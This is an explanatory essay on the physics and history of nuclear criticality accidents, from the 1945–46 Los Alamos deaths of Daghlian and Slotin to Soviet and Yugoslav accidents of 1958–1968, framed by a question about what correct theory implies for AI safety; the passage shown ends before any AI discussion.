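# Criticality accidents despite well-understood nuclear physics, and what they imply about theory and AI safety

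## How a chain reaction starts by accident, and how it is prevented

A criticality accident is a nuclear chain reaction in uranium or plutonium that is unintended or goes further than its operators intended. It can happen in a plant that processes these materials, in a laboratory experiment or in a research reactor. It usually makes little noise and does little damage to equipment, but it releases a burst of neutrons and gamma rays that can kill a person standing next to it. Physicists had worked out the theory of such reactions by the mid-1940s, yet *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint work of American and Russian specialists, lists 60 accidents up to 1999. Why did people die if the theory was right, and what does this imply for the hope that advanced AI would be made safe by a correct theory of AI agency, meaning a general account of how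 goal-pursuing systems reason and act that is good enough to predict them?

### Fission and k-effective

A nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 can split when it absorbs a neutron. This process, called fission, releases heat, radiation and more neutrons. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), the notes of a course at Los Alamos, gives an average of about 2.5 neutrons per fission for uranium-235 and 3.0 for plutonium-239. These neutrons can split other nuclei, but many leak out through the surface of the material or are absorbed without causing fission.

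Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on k-effective, or k, the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. Schlesser's course gives the example of a simplified lump of uranium. Out of 100 neutrons, 50 leak away and nuclei absorb the other 50. Of those absorptions, 40 cause fission, and each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, which makes 100 again. Since k is exactly 1, the lump is critical, meaning the reaction just sustains itself. If k is below 1, the lump is subcritical and any chain dies out.

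Now suppose someone slides a second piece of metal against the lump, and only 40 neutrons in 100 escape. The other 60 are absorbed and cause 48 fissions, which release 120 new neutrons. This makes k 1.2, so the lump is supercritical and the reaction grows by a fifth in every generation. The uranium itself is unchanged, so the growth comes from fewer neutrons escaping.

### Delayed and prompt criticality

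Nearly all fission neutrons appear at once (prompt neutrons), but a few (delayed neutrons) emerge seconds or tens of seconds later, when certain fragments of the split nucleus decay. One such fragment, bromine-87, has a half-life of 55 seconds. How fast the reaction grows depends on the delayed neutrons. Schlesser puts their fraction, written β, at about 0.007 for uranium-235 and 0.003 for plutonium-239.

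When k is only slightly above 1, the chain cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so power rises at the pace at which they arrive. A system at k = 1 is delayed critical. Once k exceeds 1 by about β, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain, and the system is prompt critical. Reactivity, written ρ and equal to (k − 1)/k, measures how far a system is from critical. Engineers call the difference in reactivity between delayed critical and prompt critical a dollar, and a hundredth of it a cent. A plutonium dollar is less than half the size of a uranium dollar, so plutonium leaves less room between a slow rise in power and a fast one.

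Above prompt critical the power grows exponentially, at a rate of

(ρ − β) / Λ

where Λ is the neutron generation time, the average interval between one generation of neutrons and the next. Schlesser writes the same law with the prompt part of k, less 1, in place of ρ − β, which makes almost no difference near criticality. In bare metal Λ is around a hundred-millionth of a second (10⁻⁸ s). In a watery solution it can be as long as a thousandth.

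For a sphere of uranium metal 10 cents above prompt critical, the excess ρ − β is a tenth of 0.007, or 0.0007. Dividing by 10⁻⁸ seconds gives a growth rate of 70,000 per second, so the power doubles roughly every 10 microseconds. In 1968 a pulsed metal reactor at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland went an estimated 18 cents above prompt critical, and McLaughlin and colleagues report that its power multiplied by 2.7 every 9.1 microseconds. For 18 cents, the formula with these rounded constants gives just under 8 microseconds.

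The formula doesn't apply to the same sphere at 10 cents above delayed critical. Schlesser's example is a uranium system at k = 1.001, which is 14.3 cents above delayed critical. Its power takes 86 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, or about a minute to double. At 10 cents the rise is slower still. The two spheres differ by one dollar, or 0.007 in k, yet the power of one rises at least six million times faster. An operator can easily stop the slow one, but nobody can stop the fast one by hand. A solution well past prompt critical is also too fast to stop by hand. With a generation time of a thousandth of a second and a k of 1.01 from prompt neutrons alone, its neutron population grows 22,000-fold in a second.

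Schlesser's conclusion that delayed neutrons are of almost no consequence to criticality safety is too strong as a general rule. Schlesser reasons that an accident may change k by as much as 0.2, and that even a 1 per cent excess takes uranium past prompt critical. This is sound for a dropped component or a vessel emptied into the wrong tank, but McLaughlin and colleagues list Soviet plant accidents in 1961 and 1962 that had no initial spike.

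### What moves a system towards criticality

Schlesser names ten factors that govern k: mass, density, shape, volume, concentration, moderation, reflection, absorbers (or poisons), enrichment, and interaction between neighbouring containers. The mass needed for criticality depends heavily on the other factors, as the course's figures for spheres show.

| Smallest critical mass | Bare metal | Metal surrounded by water | Mixed with water, bare | Mixed with water, surrounded by water |
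|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, dense alpha form | 10.2 kg | about 5.8 kg | 1.0 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Plutonium, lighter delta form | 15.6 kg | about 8 kg | 1.0 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Uranium with 93% uranium-235 | 50 kg | about 25 kg | 1.6 kg | 0.8 kg |

The largest drop in critical mass, from 50 kg of uranium to 1.6 kg, comes from moderation, the slowing of neutrons. Fission releases neutrons at about 13 million metres per second. A neutron bounces off a heavy nucleus at nearly the same speed, but it loses much of its energy when it hits a hydrogen nucleus, which has about the same mass as the neutron. After enough collisions in water, the neutron slows to about 2,000 metres per second, which makes a uranium-235 nucleus about a hundred times more likely to absorb it.

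Dilution therefore makes a weak solution safer but can make a strong one dangerous. With a water reflector, uranium's minimum critical mass is 800 grams, at about 50 grams per litre in a 16-litre sphere. If more water is added, the critical mass rises again because hydrogen also absorbs some neutrons, and below about 11 grams per litre no volume of solution can go critical. Los Alamos dissolved plutonium for decades in five-litre pots, which stay subcritical at any concentration even when surrounded by water. The same plutonium can go critical if it is diluted and poured into a larger vessel.

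Water can also leak into fissile material by accident. On 6 June 1945 experimenters at Los Alamos stacked 35.4 kg of enriched uranium cubes in a polyethylene box and began to flood the tank around it. The stack went critical before the water had covered the box. The box was not watertight, and McLaughlin and colleagues think water had probably seeped in among the cubes. Later calculations on a simplified version of the stack, with gaps of half a millimetre to a millimetre, found that this water would add 0.02 to 0.04 to k, or three to six dollars of reactivity. All three people exposed survived.

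Shape matters because neutrons escape through surfaces, and a sphere has the least surface for its volume. A critical ball of alpha plutonium in water is about the size of a baseball. If the same metal were drawn into a rod one centimetre thick, it would be nearly four metres long and have a k below 0.1. Density also affects leakage, and doubling it throughout a bare sphere cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

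A reflector is anything nearby that scatters escaping neutrons back in. A good one can halve the critical mass, which for a compact object means raising k by about a quarter. In Schlesser's example, someone mistakenly encloses a bare sphere with a k of 0.8 in a thick shell of heavy metal, which raises k to 1.0. Concrete and tools reflect neutrons, and so do people, because they are mostly water. The physicist Otto Frisch discovered this at Los Alamos during the Second World War, when he leaned over a stack of uranium-235 and saw the counter lamps, which normally flickered, glow continuously. He pulled back and removed some of the blocks in time.

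Neighbouring vessels add neutrons to one another in much the same way. Two tanks that are each safe alone may be critical side by side, which is why storage vaults have spacing rules. The remaining danger is the loss of an absorber. Boron, cadmium and lithium readily capture slow neutrons, and by Schlesser's calculation, two atoms of boron for each atom of uranium-235 lower a solution's k from 0.5 to 0.17. If the boron settles out or is left out, k goes back up. No comparable absorber exists for fast neutrons, so boron offers little protection with dry metal.

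### How an excursion ends, and why it may start again

An excursion, a burst of fission power in a supercritical system, cannot grow for long, because the energy it releases changes the material. McLaughlin and colleagues give the simplest model:

Δk(t) = Δk₀ − bE(t)

Here Δk₀ is the initial excess of k over 1, E(t) is the energy released so far, and b is a constant of the particular system. Power peaks when the released energy has cancelled the excess above prompt critical. Roughly as much energy again is released before the spike ends, which leaves the system about as far below prompt critical as it began above it. A burst that starts 10 cents above prompt critical therefore leaves the system about 90 cents above delayed critical. It is still supercritical and keeps producing power at a lower level until further heating brings it down.

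In a solution, several effects supply the feedback. The liquid warms and expands, and the warmth also speeds up the slow neutrons. In KEWB, an American programme of deliberate excursions in uranium solution, these effects reduced reactivity by about 2 cents per degree at 30°C. Warming alone did not stop larger bursts, and the evidence suggests that gas also played a part. Fission fragments break up water molecules and leave tiny gas bubbles at pressures of 10 to 1,000 atmospheres. The bubbles push the liquid apart and let more neutrons escape. A violent burst can also throw part of the liquid out of the vessel.

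Most of these changes are temporary. The bubbles merge and escape, the liquid cools, and the power climbs again unless someone has altered the arrangement. For the October 1959 accident at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, McLaughlin and colleagues put the first spike at about 10¹⁷ fissions and the total at 4 × 10¹⁹, so more than 99 per cent of the fissions came after the first spike. The size of that spike depends partly on chance. In CRAC, a French series of experiments on plant accidents, a strong neutron source in the vessel started the reaction as soon as the solution went critical. Without one, the solution level could rise past prompt critical before a stray neutron set off a chain, which made the spike larger.

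Criticality accidents kill by radiation, not by exploding like a bomb. McLaughlin and colleagues assume that each fission releases 180 million electronvolts, so 10¹⁷ fissions release about 2.9 megajoules, not quite enough to heat nine litres of water from room temperature to boiling. Their figures from CRAC imply that such a burst in a cylinder 30 centimetres wide gives about 200 roentgens at four metres, or roughly 2 gray to a person (the gray is a unit of absorbed dose, equal to 100 rad). At one metre the dose would be more than ten times as high, which nobody survives. Distance and walls reduce the dose quickly, and Schlesser notes that no one in an adjoining room had ever received a lethal exposure.

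### The safeguards in order of strength

A safeguard is stronger the less it depends on people acting correctly at the time. By this measure, the strongest is favourable geometry, which means using a vessel so narrow or thin that the intended material cannot go critical in it, however full it is. An infinitely long cylinder of highly enriched uranium solution must be at least 21.5 centimetres in diameter to go critical when bare, or 14.2 centimetres when surrounded by water. A flat slab must be at least 12.5 centimetres thick when bare, or 5 centimetres when surrounded by water.

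Whether a vessel's shape is safe depends on its surroundings. Los Alamos stored solutions in pipes 15 centimetres across, which are safe standing alone in air but wider than the limit for a pipe under water. The shape also protects only while the solution stays in the vessel. In a 1973 lecture that Schlesser reprints, the safety engineer Roy Reider describes a uranium plant whose pipes and vessels all had safe shapes. A supervisor there found that an employee had put a pail under a leaking joint. A pail is a short, fat cylinder, so it lacks the protection of a narrow pipe. The supervisor posted a notice that leaks must be allowed to drip on the floor.

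Fixed absorbers come next. Plants fill large tanks with rings of borosilicate glass, put boron in stirrer rods, or wrap vessels in cadmium sheet. These work without operator action as long as they stay in place and intact, so plants have to inspect them.

Limits on mass and concentration are weaker because they are administrative controls, which depend on people weighing, sampling and recording correctly every time. A batch limit below half the smallest critical mass does keep the total subcritical if a batch is accidentally charged twice. Written rules also cover which vessels to use, in what order, and how far apart. Reider thought procedures were indispensable, and more so as the work became more hazardous. Hugh Paxton, who ran critical experiments at Los Alamos, was more cautious about them in a 1972 text that Schlesser also reprints. He wrote that inflexible rules raise the chance of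 an awkward operation that invites improvisation, and he preferred equipment that makes the proper way of working the convenient one. The two views are compatible, but Paxton's implies that an extra rule can make a plant less safe.

Alarms, shielding and distance don't prevent a chain reaction, but they limit the harm. An alarm sounds too late to protect workers from the first spike, though it can get them out of the room before a second. Thick walls protect people far better. Paxton cites an excursion at the Idaho plant in January 1961 that had trivial consequences because the process was shielded. He adds that in at least two cases a shielded process had cost less than an unshielded one would have with the extra restrictions it needed. Los Alamos eventually ran its critical experiments a quarter of a mile from the operators. McLaughlin and colleagues judge that good practice now relies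 on features built into the equipment, but that a plant that depends on no administrative controls at all is extremely difficult to achieve.

These safeguards share the principle of double contingency. Under the 1983 American national standard, process designs should in general require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions" before an accident is possible. Independence is hard to ensure. If an operator weighs a batch and a supervisor checks it, but both read the same wrong label, one error defeats both barriers. The standard also requires a finding, before any new or changed operation, that the process will stay subcritical under normal and "credible abnormal" conditions. Physicists can calculate k for any arrangement that someone describes, but deciding which abnormal arrangements are credible takes judgement, and that judgement covers only the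 arrangements people have thought of.

### What was known, and when

Scientists discovered fission in the winter of 1938–39, and Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained the first chain reaction in December 1942. When work at Los Alamos began a few months later, physicists had the theory but only rough numbers. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives two estimates from March 1943 for the bare critical mass of uranium-235, one of about 60 kg and one of 30 ± 15 kg. The true value is 46 kg. The estimate for plutonium was 10 kg, with a range of 5 to 20 kg that includes both modern figures. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin et al., 2021), the physicist Robert Serber told new arrivals that the values were "still quite uncertain".

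Measurement followed in 1944 and 1945, as soon as there was material to measure. Time and metal were short, so the wartime teams used reflected or subcritical assemblies and calculated the bare critical masses from them, according to *Foreword* (2021), which introduces a set of papers on wartime science at Los Alamos. Hutchinson and colleagues report that the first bare critical assemblies were not built until 1951 for uranium-235 and 1954 for plutonium. But a Los Alamos team had already achieved prompt criticality on 18 January 1945, by dropping a slug of uranium hydride through a hole in a larger stack of it. The whole assembly was prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second. The team called the device the Dragon and repeated the drop with larger and larger bursts until 11 February, when the heat blistered and swelled the hydride cubes.

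Paxton recalled that the people who designed the plants had to proceed without criticality guidance, and that the fuel-processing plant at Hanford, in Washington state, coped because its generous design allowed cautious operation until data arrived. Early in 1946 a team from Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, stacked small cubes at Los Alamos to imitate uranium deposits in its plant, but calculations at the time could not reliably handle such an uneven mixture. A modern computer model of one of those stacks gives k = 0.999. Tests of weapon storage in 1947 led to a rule of thumb about spacing that later proved faulty, though it erred on the cautious side.

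Guidance that plants could use came later still. The US Atomic Energy Commission issued its *Nuclear Safety Guide* in 1957, and William Stratton of Los Alamos compiled the first edition of the accident review in 1967. By 1992 Schlesser's reading list included twelve American national standards on criticality, covering subjects from alarms to training.

Reider claimed in 1973 that the theory was sound before enough material existed to cause an accident, and that there was no evidence that a lack of criticality information had contributed to any of the few mishaps up to then. He was right about the theory, but his second claim needs qualifying. In 1968, a burst at the Aberdeen reactor produced 6.09 × 10¹⁷ fissions instead of the planned 1.68 × 10¹⁷. McLaughlin and colleagues trace the excess to a control rod that passed through an unrecognised point of maximum reactivity on the way to its seat.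 This could have been predicted with the physics of 1968, but nobody had thought to calculate k with the rod in that position.

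## Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946: the deaths of Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, the physicists who died at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, were each holding a piece of reflector over a plutonium sphere when their accidents happened. Both knew that the sphere would go supercritical if the piece fell into place. At Aberdeen, by contrast, nobody had considered the control-rod position that caused the accident.

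### The sphere and the experiments

Both men worked with the same 6.2 kg plutonium sphere, which was about nine centimetres across and made in two halves with a thin coat of nickel. According to *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (The New Yorker, 2016), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, it was made hastily after the bombing of Nagasaki for another attack on Japan that never took place. It was nicknamed the "demon core" after Slotin's death.

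The sphere was of the lighter delta plutonium, and 6.2 kg of that cannot go critical alone or even under water, so it needed a better reflector. The experiments measured how much of a given reflector was enough. An experimenter put a weak neutron source beside the sphere, added reflector piece by piece, and watched the neutron counters. In a subcritical assembly, each source neutron leads on average to a total of

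1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons before the chain dies out. That is ten neutrons at a k of 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. The reciprocal of the count therefore falls towards zero as the assembly nears critical, and an experimenter who plots it after each step can see the critical point coming.

*What Has Happened to the Survivors of the Early Los Alamos Nuclear Accidents?* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979) explains that the experimenters did this by hand because the laboratory had no reliable remote-control mechanism. The scientists in charge feared that a faulty one could cause a small nuclear explosion, and believed that a meticulous person could do the work with very little exposure, even standing next to the assembly. They fully understood the danger, and hundreds of such experiments had gone well. But two deaths in some hundreds of experiments implies a risk of perhaps one in a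 few hundred each time. Long runs of success are expected at that rate, so the record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked.

### 21 August 1945

Los Alamos had already completed two similar experiments that day and had scheduled a third for the next morning, but Daghlian began it at 9:55 that night. The only other person in the laboratory was a military guard, who sat three or four metres away with his back to the work, reading a newspaper.

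The reflector was a stack of tungsten carbide bricks, each weighing 4.4 kg. Daghlian had laid four layers around the sphere and was finishing the fifth. As he moved the last brick over the stack, the counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He began to withdraw the brick, but it slipped from his hand onto the centre of the stack. The air around the sphere glowed blue because electrons and soft X-rays ionised it, and the flash lit up the guard's newspaper in an already well-lit room.

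Daghlian pushed the brick off with his right hand and took down part of the stack. By his own estimate, he stayed near the stack for at least ten minutes. When he reached the hospital half an hour after the accident, his hands were swollen, numb and tingling. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* (1948), which covers both accidents, suggests that he might have survived if he had not stayed so close. Removing the brick ended the chain reaction, but fission products in the plutonium kept giving off gamma rays, and dismantling the stack added heavily to the dose in his hands and arms.

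McLaughlin and colleagues calculate that if Daghlian's assembly was no more than 15 cents over, the brick must have lain on it for several seconds. They also note that the first spike in both Los Alamos accidents was similar, per litre of metal, to the one in a later plutonium accident in Siberia, which would put each at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ fissions. Daghlian's total was about 10¹⁶. On these rough numbers, most of his fissions came after the spike, in the seconds while the brick was still in place.

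On 2 October the laboratory repeated the experiment to find out what dose he had received. This time the assembly reached only about 60 cents above delayed critical, well short of prompt critical, but it still produced 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, enough to kill someone standing over it.

### 21 May 1946

Nine months later Slotin was about to leave Los Alamos for the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and was handing over his duties to Alvin Graves. He wanted to return to his pre-war research in biophysics and radiobiology in Chicago, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). That afternoon he decided that an unscheduled experiment would be the best way to teach Graves, even though six other people were in the room.

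This time the reflector was beryllium, in two half-shells, the lower 33 centimetres across and the upper 23. Earlier tests had shown that shells of these sizes would make the sphere critical if they closed around it, so the experimenter had to keep them apart.

Slotin first rested the upper shell on aluminium spacers an inch thick. He held it with his left thumb in a hole at the top, removed the spacers, and lowered one edge onto the lower shell. He put the blade of a screwdriver under the opposite edge, and it was then the only thing holding the gap open. At 3:20 in the afternoon, he was working the blade outwards to narrow the gap when it slipped and the shell dropped. Hempelmann and colleagues say he used spacers earlier in the procedure, though popular retellings often say he used none.

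Five of the seven people facing the assembly saw the blue glow, even in the sunlit room. Los Alamos History's *The Slotin Accident* cites security guard Patrick Cleary, who later recalled also feeling a wave of intense heat. Slotin threw the upper shell to the floor. The others ran out and drove to the infirmary.

As in the first accident, nobody was wearing a film badge, which records a person's radiation dose on photographic film. The badges were in a lead box about 30 metres away. Slotin asked for someone to put them on the assembly, and the physicist Raemer Schreiber did so, then went back again for his colleagues' coats. The film was of little use because the neutrons had been released in the first flash. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory tells this story to warn its staff that people who have had a heavy dose may not be fit to think rationally, and that the safest thing is to get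 as far away as possible.

### Yields, doses and survivors

| | Daghlian, 21 August 1945 | Slotin, 21 May 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Total fissions | about 10¹⁶ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Time before he removed the reflector | probably several seconds | probably under half a second |
| Dose (Hempelmann and colleagues) | 200 rad from neutrons and 110 from gamma rays (3.1 gray in all) | 1,000 rad from neutrons and 114 from gamma rays (11.1 gray in all) |
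| Weighted dose (McLaughlin and colleagues) | 510 rem (5.1 sievert) | 2,100 rem (21 sievert) |
| Survival | 24 to 28 days | 9 days |
| Others exposed | 1 person, about 50 rem (0.5 sievert) | 7 people, 37 to 360 rem (0.37 to 3.6 sievert) |

The two sets of doses for the operators match almost exactly if each rad of neutrons in the first set is counted twice. The guard's dose is less certain. Hempelmann and colleagues put it at about 8 rad (0.08 gray), which would match 50 rem only if each rad of neutrons counted six times. They say that Daghlian lived for 24 days, while McLaughlin and colleagues say 28 and other accounts give 25.

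Slotin received over three times Daghlian's absorbed dose from less than a third as many fissions. The likely reason is that Slotin was bent over a light beryllium shell with his hand on it, while more than 200 kg of tungsten carbide surrounded Daghlian's sphere. At the higher dose, Slotin's gut failed within days, whereas Daghlian's blood-forming tissue failed over several weeks.

With no badge readings to use, physicists estimated the doses from the victims' blood. Neutrons turn some of the body's sodium into radioactive sodium-24, so its activity indicates how many slow neutrons the body held. Calculating a dose also requires the energy of the incoming neutrons, which nobody had measured in 1948. The laboratory assumed an average of 0.35 million electronvolts and acknowledged that a value three times as high would also be reasonable. With better measurements, the estimate of Slotin's neutron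 dose rose from 386 rad to 1,000 rad (3.9 to 10 gray). Early estimates of the number of fissions also varied by a factor of about ten, with five estimates from gamma-ray readings taken on the day of the accident ranging from 4.4 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

Hempelmann and colleagues followed six of the survivors for more than ten years. By 1978 two had died of acute leukaemia, 19 and 33 years after their exposure. Graves had died of a heart attack about 20 years after his exposure, and another man had died at 83 with severe anaemia. The remaining two were in excellent health. Hempelmann and colleagues thought the leukaemias were probably late effects of the radiation, but the guard's brother had also died of leukaemia, and six people are too few to prove the link.

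### A recalculation of Slotin's accident

Oettingen (2018), in *Criticality analysis of the Louis Slotin accident*, modeled the second accident on a computer, including the sphere, the shells, the table, the walls and the nearest people. Without the beryllium shells, k is about 0.75 in the model. The lower shell raises it to 0.85, and closing the upper shell over the sphere raises it to 1.002. The upper shell adds 0.15 when the lower one is in place but would add only about 0.08 on its own, because with both shells it also reflects neutrons that the lower shell has sent back up.

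In this model, a dollar of reactivity is about 0.002 in k, so the shell in Slotin's hand was worth more than 70 dollars. The assembly went critical with the upper shell still tilted by 0.28 to 0.29 degrees, which leaves a gap of little more than a millimetre on the open side of a shell 23 centimetres across. Closing almost all of that gap took the assembly from delayed critical to prompt critical.

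Slotin's body supplied about 0.0021 of the final k, or roughly one dollar, and his left hand on the shell accounted for about 60 per cent of this. Graves and another man standing nearby made almost no difference. Without Slotin, the closed shells would have been only slightly above delayed critical, where power rises slowly. This fits the earlier tests, in which these shells had brought the sphere to criticality. The effect of a nearby body on reactivity was familiar from Frisch's wartime scare. But someone who knew only that the closed shells were critical could have underestimated what would happen if they closed under his hand.

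Oettingen took the figure of 10 cents of excess reactivity from McLaughlin and colleagues, read it as 10 cents above prompt critical, and adjusted the unknown share of plutonium-240 in the sphere until the model matched. The match required 4.55 per cent with one set of nuclear data and 3.5 per cent with another. The model is therefore not independent evidence of how far above critical the assembly went. McLaughlin and colleagues had inferred the 10 cents from the yield and a guess at how quickly Slotin moved. The critical gap and the conclusion that his body made the difference both depend on that inference and on Oettingen's reading and adjustment. The reactivity worth of the hand and body is more certain, because both sets of data give nearly the same value.

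### What failed

Both men knew the relevant theory. Daghlian saw from his counters that the last brick would make the assembly supercritical, and he dropped it while pulling it away. Slotin was using shells that colleagues had shown to be critical when closed, and he had helped write the laboratory's report on Daghlian's accident, which Hempelmann and colleagues cite.

Daghlian and Slotin had no safeguard against a slip of the hand. In both experiments the movable piece of reflector was above the sphere, so gravity pulled the assembly towards the supercritical state. If the movable piece had been raised from below, a slip would have opened the assembly instead of closing it. Slotin's spacers gave some protection, since a shell resting on an inch of aluminium cannot close. Once he took them out, the assembly stayed safe only as long as he held the screwdriver still. This was the weakest form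 of administrative control, because it depended on one person's grip as well as on his following a rule.

People often name Daghlian's working alone as a cause of his accident. A second physicist could hardly have caught the brick, but he might have objected to starting the experiment the night before it was scheduled, and he could have ordered Daghlian away from the stack afterwards. Slotin's seven onlookers didn't help him, and they were exposed too. He was the resident expert demonstrating the procedure to his successor, so the person best placed to object was there to learn from him.

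Both men were also departing from the plan, as Daghlian was working ahead of schedule and Slotin's demonstration was unscheduled. Wartime urgency, the explanation given in popular histories, may be why people began doing this work by hand. It doesn't explain Slotin's demonstration, which took place nine months after Japan's surrender, with no deadline requiring it that afternoon.

### Warnings, news and the end of hand work

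The experimenters called this work "tickling the dragon's tail", a name that popular accounts trace to a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman. In the best-known warning, Enrico Fermi reportedly told Slotin and others that they would be "dead within a year" if they went on doing the test that way. Hempelmann and colleagues don't mention it, and neither do McLaughlin and colleagues in their account of the accident. It may be true, but it is the sort of remark that people remember or embellish after a death. The laboratory's reasoning about remote control, and the cars and film badges it had in place for an accident, are better evidence that colleagues saw the danger. The film badge that belonged under the assembly table was missing on the day of the accident.

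The public heard of Slotin's accident within days. On 26 May the Associated Press, citing the Army, reported that four injured men had left hospital and that the "immediate condition" of four others was satisfactory. Slotin, one of those four others, died on 30 May. Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, calls the accident "remarkably non-secret for the time". That is fair of the event itself, but the technical details took much longer to appear, and Hempelmann and colleagues were still adding to them 33 years later.

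*Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* (Zeilig, 2016) tells a heroic version of the story, in which Slotin gave his life to save his friends. This is partly right, because his body shielded Graves, and throwing off the shell stopped a reaction that would otherwise have continued after the spike. But most of the fissions had probably happened before he could move, and his friends were in the room because of his demonstration.

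The Nuclear Museum reports that Wellerstein found documents showing that Los Alamos melted the sphere down in the summer of 1946 and recast the plutonium for a new weapon. APS News says instead that the sphere exploded in one of the Bikini tests, five weeks after Slotin's death, but the documents are better evidence.

Los Alamos stopped its criticality work after Slotin's death and never resumed it by hand. Schreiber, who had returned for the coats, designed remote-controlled machines and television cameras to replace the experimenter at the table. Malenfant (1996) notes in *Lessons learned from early criticality accidents* that over the next fifty years the lessons of four early accidents, including these two, went into standards, codes and formal procedures. Experimenters at Los Alamos still caused accidental bursts, but from a distance, and Paxton recalled in 1999 that none had done any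 harm.

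## Later accidents among trained experimenters, from Mayak in 1958 to Sarov in 1997

Remote control ended the deaths in Los Alamos's critical experiments, but between 1958 and 1997 ten people died beside critical assemblies elsewhere, in six accidents in the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Argentina and Russia. That is nearly half of the 21 deaths McLaughlin and colleagues count in all criticality accidents up to 1999. Most of the ten were specialists whose job was to know how close an assembly was to critical. Nine died while setting up an experiment or clearing up after one, not during the measurement.

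### Mayak, January 1958

Mayak, a Soviet plant in the Urals that processed plutonium and enriched uranium, had had two criticality accidents by the end of 1957. Many of its vessels were big enough to go critical, and its staff had only calculations, not measurements, of how much solution each could safely hold. To measure the safe limits, the plant set up a small station for critical experiments in a separate room of the main process building. Two months later, an accident there killed three people.

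A dedicated team ran the experiments from a control panel a few metres from the vessel, behind a tank of water half a metre thick. On 2 January, their first shift of the new year, they used a larger vessel than before, a steel cylinder 75 cm across that could hold more than 400 litres. They added uranium solution in measured amounts and tracked the neutron count as the solution approached criticality, much as Daghlian and Slotin had done. The measurement went as planned.

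The written procedure then required them to drain the solution through a pipe into six-litre bottles of favourable geometry until the vessel was empty. This was slow, and after filling some of the bottles, the team judged the remaining solution to be far below critical and decided to pour it out by hand. They removed the neutron source and unbolted the vessel from its stand, and three of them lifted it. There was a flash, and the solution shot up to the ceiling five metres above.

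If 40 litres remained, they would have stood only 9 cm deep in so wide a vessel. A flat layer of such solution that shallow cannot go critical in air, so the vessel would have been safe on its stand. But 9 cm is more than the 5 cm limit for a layer with water on both sides, and three people holding the vessel reflect neutrons back into it as part of that water would. The shape of the liquid matters just as much. A 9 cm layer has nearly twice the surface of a sphere of the same volume, so most of its neutrons escape. When someone moves or tilts the vessel, the liquid gathers into a deeper pool on one side and fewer neutrons get out.

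According to McLaughlin and colleagues, this combination of reflection and changed shape took the solution past prompt critical. With the source gone, the chain reaction probably started late, which made the burst larger. The burst produced about 2 × 10¹⁷ fissions. The three experimenters who lifted the vessel each received about 6,000 rad (60 gray) and died within six days. A fourth, who stood two and a half metres away, received 600 rad (6 gray). She survived, but had lasting health problems and some years later went blind in both eyes.

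McLaughlin and colleagues list the team's ignorance of how sharply reactivity changes with the shape of a shallow solution as one of the causes. Unlike the experts at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, this team had a gap in its knowledge. The theory had no such gap, since physicists had known for more than a decade that a compact shape keeps neutrons in. Draining the vessel into the bottles would have protected the team even without this knowledge, as would a stand that made the vessel hard to unbolt.

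The plant dismantled the apparatus and ended the experiments. This removed the hazard but also stopped the measurements the plant had wanted for its other vessels.

### Vinča, October 1958

On 15 October 1958, six people were working at the Boris Kidrich Institute in Vinča, Yugoslavia, near an unshielded tank of natural uranium rods in heavy water, which slows neutrons but absorbs very few of them. The team wanted to irradiate some foils as strongly as possible without going critical, so they raised the water in steps. In a subcritical assembly the neutron count climbs after each step and then levels off. After the last step two of the three counters levelled off, while the third behaved erratically and the team disconnected it. The method was sound, but the other two counters had reached their highest possible reading, which looks the same as levelling off, and the power was still rising.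 After five to eight minutes one of the experimenters smelled ozone, which radiation produces in air, and the team used the cadmium safety rods to stop the reaction. Nobody had linked these rods to the instruments, so they could not drop automatically. The assembly had produced about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ fissions. The six received between 205 and 433 rem (2 to 4.3 sievert), and one of them died.

### Chelyabinsk-70, April 1968

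Chelyabinsk-70, now Snezhinsk, was a Soviet nuclear weapons centre in the southern Urals. Its specialists used a machine called FKBN, which raised the lower part of an assembly on a vertical lift. On Friday 5 April 1968 they built a hollow sphere of enriched uranium, containing 43 kg of uranium-235, inside a thick reflector of natural uranium. Two of them stayed after hours to repeat the assembly with one change. They planned to fill the 11 cm cavity at its centre with a ball of polyethylene, a hydrogen-rich plastic.

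The two men still had to fit the upper half of the reflector, which weighed 308 kg. They could not lower it remotely, so the senior specialist used an overhead hoist with a hand-held controller while the junior one stood beside the machine and guided the metal with both hands. Just before the upper half touched the core, the assembly went past prompt critical.

The investigators named the position of the lower half of the reflector as the primary cause. The rules required it to hang 100 mm below the core during this step, so that lowering the upper half could not make the assembly critical. Nobody had lowered it after the daytime experiment, so it was only 30 mm below. The upper half came down at about 100 mm per second, which added reactivity at around 40 dollars per second. At that rate, the assembly goes from delayed to prompt critical in a fortieth of a second, while the upper half moves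 2.5 mm. The safety system dropped the lower half and ended the reaction, but only after the burst.

The junior specialist, half a metre away, received between 20 and 40 sievert and died three days later. His senior colleague, 1.7 metres away, received 5 to 10 sievert and lived for 54 days. Before the ambulance took them away, the senior specialist estimated both doses and wrote up the accident in the logbook. His entry ends: "The polyethylene contribution exceeded the expected magnitude."

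That was an avoidable error of physics. A ball full of hydrogen was bound to add reactivity by slowing neutrons, but he misjudged how much. The centre's rule was to assume that every unmeasured system is critical, and he wrote the evening's procedure without applying it.

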